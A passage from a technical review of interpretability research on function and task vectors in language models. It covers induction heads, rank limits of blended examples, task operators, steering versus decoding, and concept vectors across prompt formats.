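| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| Capitalise first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% | 89% | 68% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% | 24% | 94% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% | 17% | 47% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% | 12% | 17% |

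Composition works strikingly well for the capitals in GPT-J, where the composed vector is nearly twice as accurate as a prompt with ten examples. Perhaps inferring two operations at once from a prompt is hard for GPT-J, whereas each of the three simpler prompts demonstrates a more familiar task. In Llama 2 13B the result reverses, with accuracies of 86% for ten examples, 73% for the direct vector and only 37% for the composed vector. Llama can do the combined task, and a single vector can represent it, but the vector arithmetic doesn't produce a good one.

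In GPT-J, composition fails on antonyms and French for a different reason. The direct vectors score only 2% and 16% on these tasks, so even a sum that matched them perfectly would score poorly. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when selecting a word and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms. The results support this for some pairs of operations, but they depend on the model as much as on the task.

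### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Before function vectors, induction heads were the leading candidates for the mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces this behavior to two heads working together in different layers. It also argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying and in large models as well as small ones. The claim about learning beyond literal copying matters here because copying can't produce "late" in the antonym prompt, where the word has not yet appeared.

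Function vector heads and induction heads look similar on a prompt with examples, since both attend to tokens that followed earlier inputs. To tell them apart, Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only copying helps. Three of their ten function vector heads also behaved like induction heads on these sequences, while the other seven did so weakly or not at all.

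Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To compute the induction score, they gave each model 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention a head pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came after that same token in the first. Their function-vector score is the average causal effect used by Todd and colleagues. The top 2% of heads on each score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five.

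The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most of the models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score. An experiment that removes induction heads can therefore remove function-vector heads by accident.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this in their ablations, which replaced a head's output with its average over many tasks. This removes what is specific to the current prompt without giving the later layers a wholly unusual input. They measured accuracy with ten examples in the prompt on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the heads. Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing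 function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model both mattered about equally.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on answers to prompts with examples, while the induction score measures an attention pattern on random tokens. Heads selected for their effect on prompts with examples are likely to matter for other prompts of that kind, even if the tasks are new. This doesn't affect the other finding, that induction heads with low function-vector scores matter barely more than random heads in the larger models.

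Earlier research reached a different conclusion partly because it measured something else. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tracks how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models. Using a long text to predict its next word and inferring a rule from ten pairs are evidently different abilities, though researchers have called both in-context learning.

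The two kinds of head also appear at different times in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, after which their scores kept rising until the end. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined. None of the final induction heads had high function-vector scores earlier in training.

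A head may first learn to copy through induction, and training may then turn it into something more useful. Or these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, because function-vector heads without notable induction scores matter a great deal on their own. They acknowledge that it doesn't account for heads whose induction scores are low throughout training. Accuracy on prompts with examples also begins to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads do, so something other than function-vector heads presumably produces the early gains. Removing induction heads during training would be a direct test, which they leave to future work.

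### Finding the heads without shuffled prompts

Causal mediation takes a lot of compute. Testing GPT-J's 448 heads on 18 tasks, with 25 prompts per task, requires 201,600 runs with a replaced head. The method also needs a shuffled version of each prompt. Adler and colleagues instead compare what a head does in a prompt with what it does on average in ordinary text.

Their method starts with one pass over a large sample of text. For each head, they record W_st, the average attention that a token of type s pays to a token of type t when t is present, and μ_t, the average vector that the head reads from t. For a new context X that ends in s, and in which no token occurs twice, these averages give a prediction ẑ of the head's output:

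Â_st = W_st / Σ_(t' in X) W_st'

ẑ = Σ_(t in X) Â_st μ_t

The first line rescales the average attention so that it sums to 1 over the tokens in this context. The second uses it to mix the average vectors. If z is the head's real output, its deviation is

D = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way, so D is then 0. Suppose that, on average, an arrow pays equal attention to "hot" and "cold". The prediction for the prompt "hot → cold, early →" then gives the two words equal weight. If the head attends almost entirely to "cold" because it is the output of an example, the real vector differs from the prediction and D rises. D also rises if the head reads something from "cold" that the word does not usually carry, such as its role as an opposite.

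Adler and colleagues select the heads with the largest deviations on a task and build a function vector from the differences between their real and predicted outputs. They report that this vector transfers to new prompts about as accurately as one built from heads chosen by causal mediation. Once the averages for ordinary text have been computed, selecting the heads takes a single forward pass, and one prompt that shows the behaviour can be enough. The method is less specific than causal mediation, because a head can also deviate when it tracks grammar or position. A researcher therefore has to add the vector and check the answers before concluding that a head with a large D carries the task.

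Adler and colleagues applied the same comparison over the course of training in Pythia models of three sizes. They replaced every head's output with its predicted value wherever the current token was among the 1,000 most common. Up to about step 100, this did not worsen next-token prediction, although the models had already improved a good deal. The predicted values ignore word order, so at that stage the heads contributed nothing that depended on it. The replacement began to worsen next-token prediction around step 128, and its effect kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form, and afterwards. This fits the order that Yin and Steinhardt found, but the measure covers all computation that depends on context, so it can't show whether function-vector heads caused the later growth.

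### Vision-language models

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to two models that take images as well as text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each example in the prompts is an image with the names of two objects in it. The second object has a certain relation to the first, such as being above it. The model then gets a new image and the name of one object in it, and must name the object that has the same relation to that one. The contrast prompts mix different relations. Again, only a few heads had strong causal effects, and most were in the intermediate layers. Fu and colleagues took the top ten for each relation.

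The vectors themselves helped only a little. On artificial images with objects not used to build the vectors, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3% with four examples in the prompt and 23.3% with the function vector. OpenFlamingo scored 9.4% and 11%. A likely reason is the models' weak in-context learning, since attention heads can't carry much information about a relation that the model has barely inferred. Each image shows one object in each of four directions, so choosing among these four at random would give 25%. Qwen3-VL reached only 26.8% with four examples on the main set of artificial images.

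Fu and colleagues then trained the vectors directly on 1,000 images, leaving the models' weights unchanged. Accuracy on the new objects rose to 72.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only to 13.6% in OpenFlamingo. Qwen3-VL can evidently find the right object when given a suitable vector. But that vector came from training, so the gain doesn't show that the model forms one from examples.

Fu and colleagues also combined vectors for simple directions into weighted sums that represent diagonal ones, such as "above left". They used one solved example to set the weights, giving a direction more weight the more probable its vector made the correct answer. In Qwen3-VL, the weighted sum scored 45.1% on diagonal relations, compared with 28.7% for four examples in the prompt. In OpenFlamingo, the scores were 16.8% and 8.1%.

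## How task vectors form, and which tasks one vector cannot hold

Hendel, Todd and their colleagues studied language models that were already trained, so they could not control the training. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* instead uses small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks, which makes it possible to see under what conditions a task vector appears.

### A running estimate in a three-layer model

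The main task was linear regression. Each prompt had its own hidden list of six weights w, which the model could infer only from the prompt's examples. Each example paired an input x of six numbers with the output y = w · x. The model had three layers and trained on 76.8 million prompts with up to 63 examples each.

To test for a task vector, the researchers copied the hidden state at an example's output into a prompt that contained only a placeholder token and a new input. The model's predictions then had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. A usable task vector had formed even though the training loss measured only how well the model predicted from examples.

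One head in the second layer attends from each output to that output and the previous one, and from each input mainly to the output just before it. This pattern suggests that the model keeps a running estimate of the task at the outputs, updates it with every example and reads it at the next input.

The vector was often weak, though. It was clearest in models with three to five layers, on problems with four to seven weights, and around the point where further examples stopped reducing the error. With five weights and four layers, it peaked after roughly four examples and then dispersed. In deeper models the information spread over several layers, perhaps because these models can compute the solution directly from all the examples and so rely less on a stored summary.

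The best layer also varied with the task. It was the second of three for linear regression and the third of six when the output was sin(w · x). The vector may be able to form so late in the linear case because a model that has found w needs only one more multiplication. These models also developed a task vector only when there was no separator between input and output, whereas Hendel and colleagues took theirs from the separator.

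### A loss that rewards a good task vector

The researchers then added a second term to the training loss, which they call the task vector prompting loss. For a prompt with k examples, the model minimises

Σ_(i=1..k) [ ℓ(M(P_i), f(x_(i+1))) + ℓ(M([z, x_test]; τ_i), f(x_test)) ]

Here f is the task, ℓ measures the error, and M is the model's prediction. P_i contains i examples and the next input, so the first term is the ordinary loss for in-context learning. In the second term, τ_i is the hidden state at the i-th example in a layer chosen in advance. Training copies τ_i to the placeholder z in a prompt without examples and penalises a wrong answer for x_test. The early layers therefore learn to encode the task in τ_i, and the later layers learn to use it.

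In eight-layer models, the vector was hardly more accurate than guessing after ordinary training. With the added loss, it was almost as accurate as a prompt full of examples if the chosen layer was in the middle or later. Accuracy on prompts with examples stayed about the same. The models also performed better on some prompts unlike those in training, such as those where the rule changed partway through. On sequences generated by hidden Markov processes, they did better than ordinarily trained models even when a tenth of the example tokens were random.

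These gains suggest that forcing the task through one state can make in-context learning more robust, although some of the benefit may come from the additional queries that the second term gives the model to learn from. Depth alone can't explain why the task is dispersed in the eight-layer model, because language models are much deeper and have useful task vectors without being trained with this loss.

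### A task vector as one blended example

Dong and colleagues approached the formation of task vectors mathematically. They studied linear transformers, which omit the softmax from attention and are simple enough to analyse. The task is again regression, but each output is now a vector, y = Wx, and the model has to infer the matrix W. Let X and Y be the matrices whose columns are the example inputs and outputs. Earlier theory had shown that the best single attention layer estimates W, up to a constant factor, as

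W′ = Y Xᵀ = Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ

and answers a query q with W′q. Each term contributes the output y_i in proportion to the similarity between q and x_i. The estimate is the same as one step of gradient descent on the examples.

Dong and colleagues then inserted an empty token between each input and output to stand for the arrow. They looked for critical points of the training loss, which are model weights where its gradient is zero and training can settle. At the critical points they found, the first layer writes a weighted sum of the examples at every arrow. If β lists the coefficients of this sum, one per example, the state at the arrow contains Xβ and Yβ, up to scaling. The weights of the linear transformers they trained closely matched this structure.

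Patching that state into a prompt without examples gives the model a single example, with input Xβ and output Yβ. The estimate becomes

W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so W′q is always a multiple of the same vector, Yβ, and the query determines only the multiple. In the linear transformers, the patched vector indeed performed about as well as a prompt with one example.

The linear combination conjecture holds that task vectors in language models work the same way. Some evidence comes from weighting a language model's attention by its effect on the loss. In layer 10, each output drew mainly on its own pair, and in layer 12, the final arrow drew on the outputs of all the examples. Patching worked best at layer 13, just after this blending. When Dong and colleagues altered the examples one at a time, later examples tended to change the vector more than earlier ones.

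It is less clear why training would produce such a blend, because the arrows did not improve accuracy in the linear models. In the theory, the blend helps only when training randomly deletes tokens, because it then serves as a backup for lost examples. Developers don't always train language models this way. Dong and colleagues suggest that position encodings and normalisation cause similar disturbances, but they don't test this.

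### Mappings that run both ways

The rank limit matters most for a task that has to map each of two word lists to the other. Take one word from each list and write "hot" as (1, 0) and its French translation "chaud" as (0, 1). The prompt contains both hot → chaud and chaud → hot. With the two examples kept separate, the estimate is

W′ = (0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, 0)ᵀ(0, 1) = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

which swaps the two words correctly. If the model instead blends the examples with equal weights, both the blended input and the blended output are (0.5, 0.5). Either query then gives (0.25, 0.25), which is equally close to both words.

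Unequal weights don't help. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the blended input is (0.8, 0.2) and the blended output is (0.2, 0.8). The query "hot" gives (0.16, 0.64), which is closest to "chaud", the correct answer. But the query "chaud" gives (0.04, 0.16), which is also closest to "chaud", so the model answers "chaud" instead of "hot".

To prove this in general, let W = abᵀ be any rank-one matrix that maps x to y and y back to x. Both Wx and Wy are multiples of the vector a, so x and y are multiples of each other, say y = cx. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. One blended example can therefore represent a two-way mapping only if each word's vector maps to itself or its negative.

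Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 7B with prompts of ten examples.

| Task | Examples, one way | Vector, one way | Examples, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
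| English and French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |

The one-way columns show the direction from the first list to the second. The two-way letter task gives the clearest result, because the model solves it perfectly from examples and the vector fails about half the time. The English and French task is less informative, because the model reaches only 54% even with examples. The vector works much better on copying letters, where it scores 98% against 100% with examples, and on antonyms, where it scores 73% against 83%. The proof predicts this if antonyms are roughly negatives of each other.

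Taken literally, however, the linear theory rules out too much. If all answers are multiples of one vector, a task vector shouldn't be able to capitalise 26 different letters either, yet it does so in 91% of cases. Llama presumably knows the letter pairs from training, so the vector only has to indicate what to do with the letter. In the two-way task, the model usually found the right letter but not the right case. The vector failed to convey the direction of conversion, which depends on the query.

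The proposed remedy is to use several vectors. Dong and colleagues keep a few examples in the prompt and patch a different task vector into every arrow, not just the last. On two-way tasks with four examples in the prompt, Llama 13B scored 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with one at every arrow. The additional vectors helped at every prompt length tested, but only by one to two points. That is a small gain if the lack of separate examples is what limits the single vector.

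### Tasks that need more than one position

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found failures on a different kind of task, where the answer depends on a whole sequence. They start from an exact identity for the output u of an attention head when the prompt contains examples:

u = w u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it ignored the examples, w is the share of its attention that goes to tokens outside the examples, and b is the examples' contribution to the output. Suppose u′ is (2, 0) for one query and (0, 2) for another, with w = 0.5 and b = (1, 1) for both. The examples change the first output to (2, 1) and the second to (1, 2). The changes are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no single added vector can produce both.

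Their task operator stores averages of w and b for every head and applies them to a prompt without examples. The averages are fixed, but the effect depends on the query because w multiplies u′. They tested it on Qwen3 8B with eight examples. Without examples or an intervention, the model scored zero on all three tasks in the table.

| Task | Examples | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
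|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to upper case | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Reverse a sequence | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Remove repeated items | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |

The function vector removes repeated items fairly well here but scores only 2.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, so the limit differs between models.

The operator also intervenes in every layer and at many positions, which gives it a large advantage over a single vector. Qwen3 4B scored only 7.8% on reversing sequences when Xiong, Sinha and colleagues applied the operator just to the fixed tokens of the prompt's template. Applying it to the query's content and the generated answer as well raised the score to 39.1%, close to the model's 43.8% with examples. Much of what one vector lacks on this task is therefore information at other positions, a different limit from the rank of a blended example.

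### Just before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined which token positions hold a transferable task vector. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In their prompts, "Q:" introduces each input and "A:" each answer. They patched the state at each of these formatting tokens into the same token of a prompt without examples, and searched for the best layer each time.

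Only the state at the colon just before the answer reliably restored the task. The states at the other formatting tokens had almost no effect on most tasks, yet a linear probe could use any of them to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained, with nearly perfect accuracy. Differences in vocabulary may help the probe, but accuracy remained high among tasks that share a vocabulary. So information about the task persists throughout the prompt, while a state that can make the model perform the task appears briefly before each answer.

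The vector extracted at that colon improves as examples accumulate. Li, Campbell and colleagues extracted vectors after 0 to 32 examples, and on 12 of the 14 tasks, accuracy with the vector rose roughly in step with accuracy from the examples themselves. The vectors also became less variable in Gemma but more variable in some Qwen3 models. The other two tasks ask how many items in a list of three are colours or fruits. The models got better at counting with more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Counting may require intermediate steps that patching a single state can't trigger.

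Tests with longer answers show how much of a task one vector covers. For some tasks that repeat one operation on several words, patching in a vector before the answer was enough for the model to produce the whole output. When the words required different operations, the vector was usually enough for only the first. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas before their answers, although patching the commas alone did not fully restore those operations. The models evidently don't represent a whole composite task in one state at the start. All these tests patch one token in one layer, so a task that fails to transfer may still have a representation spread over several tokens or layers.

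### Several tasks from one prompt

A single vector can nevertheless reflect more than one task when the tasks compete for the same answer. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed examples of up to four tasks in one prompt, with 20 examples of each. One prompt contained sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish. For "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B divided most of its probability among the four correct versions, with 52% for one and 11 to 22% for each of the others. They describe this as a weighted sum over tasks:

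P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ_t P(output | t, prompt) P(t | prompt)

The weights didn't match the proportions of the examples exactly. GPT-3.5, for instance, gave much more weight to naming a country's capital than to naming its continent or capitalising its name. In the Qwen 1.5 family, larger models followed the proportions more closely, and their most probable outputs included the answers to more tasks.

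Models don't need mixed prompts in training to split probability between the answers to two tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a model with 86 million parameters to retrieve one character from a string of eight. Within each training prompt, every example retrieved the character at the same position. When half the examples in a new prompt retrieved the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

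In Llama 3 8B, the task vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors of the separate tasks, at places that matched the proportions of the examples. To test whether this position matters, the researchers patched in the average

v = λ v_A + (1 − λ) v_B

and varied λ from 0 to 1. The model's preference shifted from task B to task A, and for intermediate values both answers received substantial probability. But irrelevant answers became more likely than with a real mixed prompt, and the probabilities followed λ less evenly, so averaging explains only part of the behaviour. The mixture also ends quickly. Once the model has produced the first token of an answer, it usually continues with a single task.

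### Known tasks and new ones

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give such mixtures a Bayesian interpretation. They trained small transformers on sequences from a few hidden sources, such as biased dice. If θ_k is the task vector for source k, the hidden state is approximately

h ≈ μ + ν + Σ_k β_k θ_k

where μ is an average state, ν encodes the current token, and the weights β_k sum to 1. Each β_k closely followed the probability that source k had produced the sequence. Suppose one die shows a six half the time and another a sixth of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After two sixes, the probability of the first die is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/36) = 0.9, so the state should contain 0.9 θ₁ + 0.1 θ₂. Setting the weights to other values moved the models' predictions towards the corresponding mixture.

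This works for sources the model learned in training. With enough variety in training, the models could also predict dice that weren't in the training data, using a separate set of directions. Removing the directions of the known task vectors eliminated the benefit of context for the main training dice but reduced it by only 12% for new dice. Removing the other directions reduced it by 4% for the main training dice and 96% for new dice. Yan and colleagues found a similar separation between ordinary word tasks and unnatural variants of them in 12 pretrained language models, but they didn't intervene on those models.

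The accounts differ on where a task vector's content comes from. One treats the vector as a blended example, so its content comes from the prompt and it can describe a new mapping of low enough rank. The other treats it as a mixture of tasks learned in training, and the prompt only sets how much each task contributes. Failure on two-way tasks fits both accounts. Under the mixture account, a prompt that capitalises half its letters and lowercases the other half should give a vector midway between two familiar tasks. The model would then choose the wrong case about half the time, close to the result that Dong and colleagues attribute to rank. The exceptions, copying and finding antonyms, also fit both accounts, since each is presumably familiar as a single task.

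Other results better distinguish a Bayesian mixture of known tasks from a summary computed from the examples. In Dong and colleagues' test, later examples had more influence than earlier ones. This counts against an exact Bayesian mixture, because its weights don't depend on the order of independent examples. The regression models in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* formed a usable vector even though the regression weights varied continuously, which left no short list of tasks to choose from. That favours a summary computed from the examples, which is also how Yan and colleagues explain predictions for new dice.

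Neither account guarantees that a compact vector exists. A task vector requires the hidden state to settle into a function of the hidden source and the most recent tokens. Yan and colleagues trained another model on random tokens with a long string of balanced brackets scattered among them, where the string was the hidden source. The model's hidden state did not settle in this way, because the model kept track of the entire sequence of brackets so far.

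## What the vector stores: the concept, the format or the output words

A vector that makes a model give antonyms might work by raising the probability of words that often serve as answers, encoding the kind of prompt it came from, or representing oppositeness itself. Only the last would make it an abstract representation of the function. High accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities, especially when the test prompts resemble those that produced the vector.

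### Rebuilding a vector from its words

Todd and colleagues read their function vectors as Hendel and colleagues read task vectors, by applying the model's last step and listing the most probable tokens. For most tasks, these tokens were possible answers. The capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the French vector gave nonsense.

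They then tested whether these words are enough to make a vector work. They kept only the k most probable tokens of the decoded distribution, which gives a shortened distribution Q_k, and searched for a new vector that decodes to it:

v̂_k = argmin_v CE(Q_k, D(v))

D(v) is the distribution v decodes to, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. If the original vector worked by promoting its top words, the rebuilt vector should work about as well. The table gives accuracy on prompts that contain only the query.

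| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, vectors rebuilt from the top 100 words reproduce almost none of the effect. Poor optimisation can't explain this, since the rebuilt vectors matched the shortened distributions very closely. Capitals are the main exception. Promoting city names may explain part of the effect there, although the scores varied a lot between runs.

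The good antonym score in the last column is weak evidence that the vector stores output words. The rebuilt vector has only a few thousand entries but must match 50,000 probabilities, so rebuilding it comes close to copying the original. The French vector's top tokens are nonsense, for example, yet its full reconstruction works nearly as well as the original. Other rebuilt vectors in that column decode to almost the same distribution but lose much of the effect, so some directions that matter for the task must have little influence on the decoded words.

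### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares how well a vector steers a model with how well the answer can be read from the model's hidden states with the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's last step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens shows the right answer but steering fails.

The study covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The 12 tasks included antonyms, capitals, plurals, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. Nadaf built each vector by averaging the state at the last token over 15 prompts with examples and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. A task counted as steerable if the vector gave more than 10% accuracy at the best strength and layer. It counted as decodable if the lens placed the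 answer's first token among its top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer of an unsteered run.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, ten were only steerable, three (all in Mistral) were only decodable, and one was neither. In one of the ten, which used the base version of Llama, steering produced the right capital in 88% of cases, but the lens showed it in at most 5.6% at any layer.

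A hidden state might contain the answer in a form that the lens misses, so Nadaf tried two stronger decoding methods. A simplified "tuned lens", which rescales and shifts each entry of the hidden state before decoding, closed only one of 14 gaps (this analysis counted a few more gaps than the main one). A nonlinear probe, tested on words absent from its training data and compared with a control probe trained on shuffled labels, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The clearest result came from naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the probe scored 91% and the control 35%.

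Three of the five remaining cases concern the colours of objects, and they are poor evidence that the information is missing. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe with ten guesses can succeed by listing them all. The control probe scored between 88% and 99% this way, which left little room for a real signal to raise the score.

The scoring also favours steering. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, usually five, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first token immediately. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of the base Llama on capitals, it still showed the answer in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. At the last layer the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the figure there should be much higher for a model that answers 88% of these queries correctly. Either the steered model usually wrote something else first,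 or the lens was scoring the wrong token. The steering figures are not stable either, since another table gives an average of 66.5% across prompt templates for the same model and task.

Nadaf's direct decoding of the vectors is less exposed to these problems. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of the 50 most probable tokens matched any correct answer to the task, depending on the model. The share was low even for vectors with more than 90% accuracy. First letters were a partial exception, because about 82% of the top tokens in the base Llama were single characters. These results support the output-word account less than do the lists of capitals and plurals that Todd and colleagues found. The difference may come from the method, as Nadaf subtracted whole hidden states and Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of selected heads.

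The vectors also tended to work best when Nadaf added them in early or middle layers, well before the lens could show an answer. This fits the view that they start a computation that later layers complete. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, adding the colour vector raised the share of answers readable through the lens from 1.2% to 91.8%. But in Llama and Gemma, steering barely changed the lens readings on tasks that were steerable but not decodable. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write answer information into the residual stream in Mistral and redirect attention or MLP activity in the other two families, but the study did not trace which components produce the effect.

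### The same relation in another format

If a vector represents a relation, it should work however the prompt asks for that relation. Small changes in wording do little harm. Nadaf took antonym vectors from one template, such as "The opposite of X is", and used them in others, such as "antonym(X) =". In the base Llama, accuracy was 74% both within and across templates. Accuracy fell most for translation into Spanish, from 83% to 66%. But every template contained a word that named the task, so the model did not need the vector to identify the task. Every template also asked for a free-form answer.

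Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the format more widely. They wrote prompts for seven relations, including antonym, cause and effect, and singular to plural. Each relation had open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

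They selected attention heads in two ways. The first used the causal score of Todd and colleagues, averaged over all formats, which yields function vectors. The second used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they made a table of the cosine similarities between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between this table and a second one, which has a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair.

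A head has a high correlation if, for example, it gives similar outputs for open-ended and multiple-choice questions about antonyms, but different outputs for antonyms and plurals. A head that gives similar outputs for all multiple-choice prompts, whatever the relation, has a low correlation. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations a concept vector.

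The two methods picked almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. The top five heads on each score did not overlap in any model, and the top 20 shared between zero and four heads. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although they retained some information about format. Function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice prompts with the chosen word instead of its letter, so the letter answers alone do not explain the difference.

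Two nearly orthogonal vectors can still share a component. Suppose the first coordinate represents the relation and the other two represent two formats. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) then have the same relation component, but their cosine similarity is only 1/10 because the format components are larger. The patching results of Opiełka and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in Llama 3.1 70B. They patched a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open English prompts with disrupted examples. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, compared with only 0.02 in the reverse direction. The heads with the largest effects again included several function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads.

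Each prompt in the steering test contained three examples of one relation, followed by two of English-to-French translation. The models normally continued translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first relation. On one prompt ending in "salty", Llama 3.1 70B without steering gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers steered with antonym vectors of different origins.

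| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the French function vector encodes both the relation and the language. The multiple-choice vector mostly produces the bracket that opens an answer in its own prompts. The concept vector favours "sweet" in all three cases.

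In all four models, concept vectors from different formats had more similar effects on the output distribution than function vectors did. This is stronger evidence than the grouping by relation, which results partly from the researchers choosing heads for that property. In a test with Spanish words, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms. The vectors seem to strengthen the relation, while the prompt determines the language.

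Function vectors still had the larger effect when the formats matched. Concept vectors can strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows but can't introduce one, so they did almost nothing when the prompt contained only the query.

### Instructions instead of examples

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" sets the same task as a list of countries and their capitals. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions for about 50 tasks. Instructions contain no answers to shuffle, so they made uninformative prompts by replacing each instruction with text of similar length and probability, taken from random tokens, Wikipedia or the instructions for other tasks. They then scored the heads as before and kept the top 20.

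On prompts with only the query, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the heads selected with instructions mostly differed from those selected with examples. The two sets of 20 had seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 1,024 ≈ 0.4 heads on average, about a tenth of the four actually shared.

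The count of shared heads may also understate how much the mechanisms overlap. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 heads for examples had an average causal effect 4.8 times that of the top 20 for instructions. Information from an instruction seems to be spread over more heads, so a cut-off at 20 captures less of it. The activations of the shared heads were also more alike in later layers.

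Davidson and colleagues also tested whether the vectors carry different information by adding both at once. This usually worked better than adding either alone, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

In the other test, they selected heads using one kind of prompt and combined them with activations from the other kind. Accuracy always fell, but usually less when they combined instruction heads with activations from examples than when they combined example heads with activations from instructions. They infer that instruction heads play a minor role in learning from examples, while example heads are less useful for instructions.

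Base models already yield good vectors from examples, but vectors from instructions work much better after post-training, which teaches a model to follow requests. OLMo 2's developers released a version of the model after each step of post-training. Across these versions, instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They changed little after the final step, reinforcement learning.

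Several base models performed the tasks well when Davidson and colleagues gave them vectors from their post-trained versions, though the Llama 3.2 models gained little or nothing. Where this worked, the base model could evidently carry out the task once it had the vector. Post-training seems to have mainly improved the model's ability to turn an instruction into the vector.

In these experiments, the method found no single representation common to instructions and examples. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments can't rule one out. A common state could appear after the selected heads have written to the residual stream, and comparing heads would miss it.

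### Negation in new sentences

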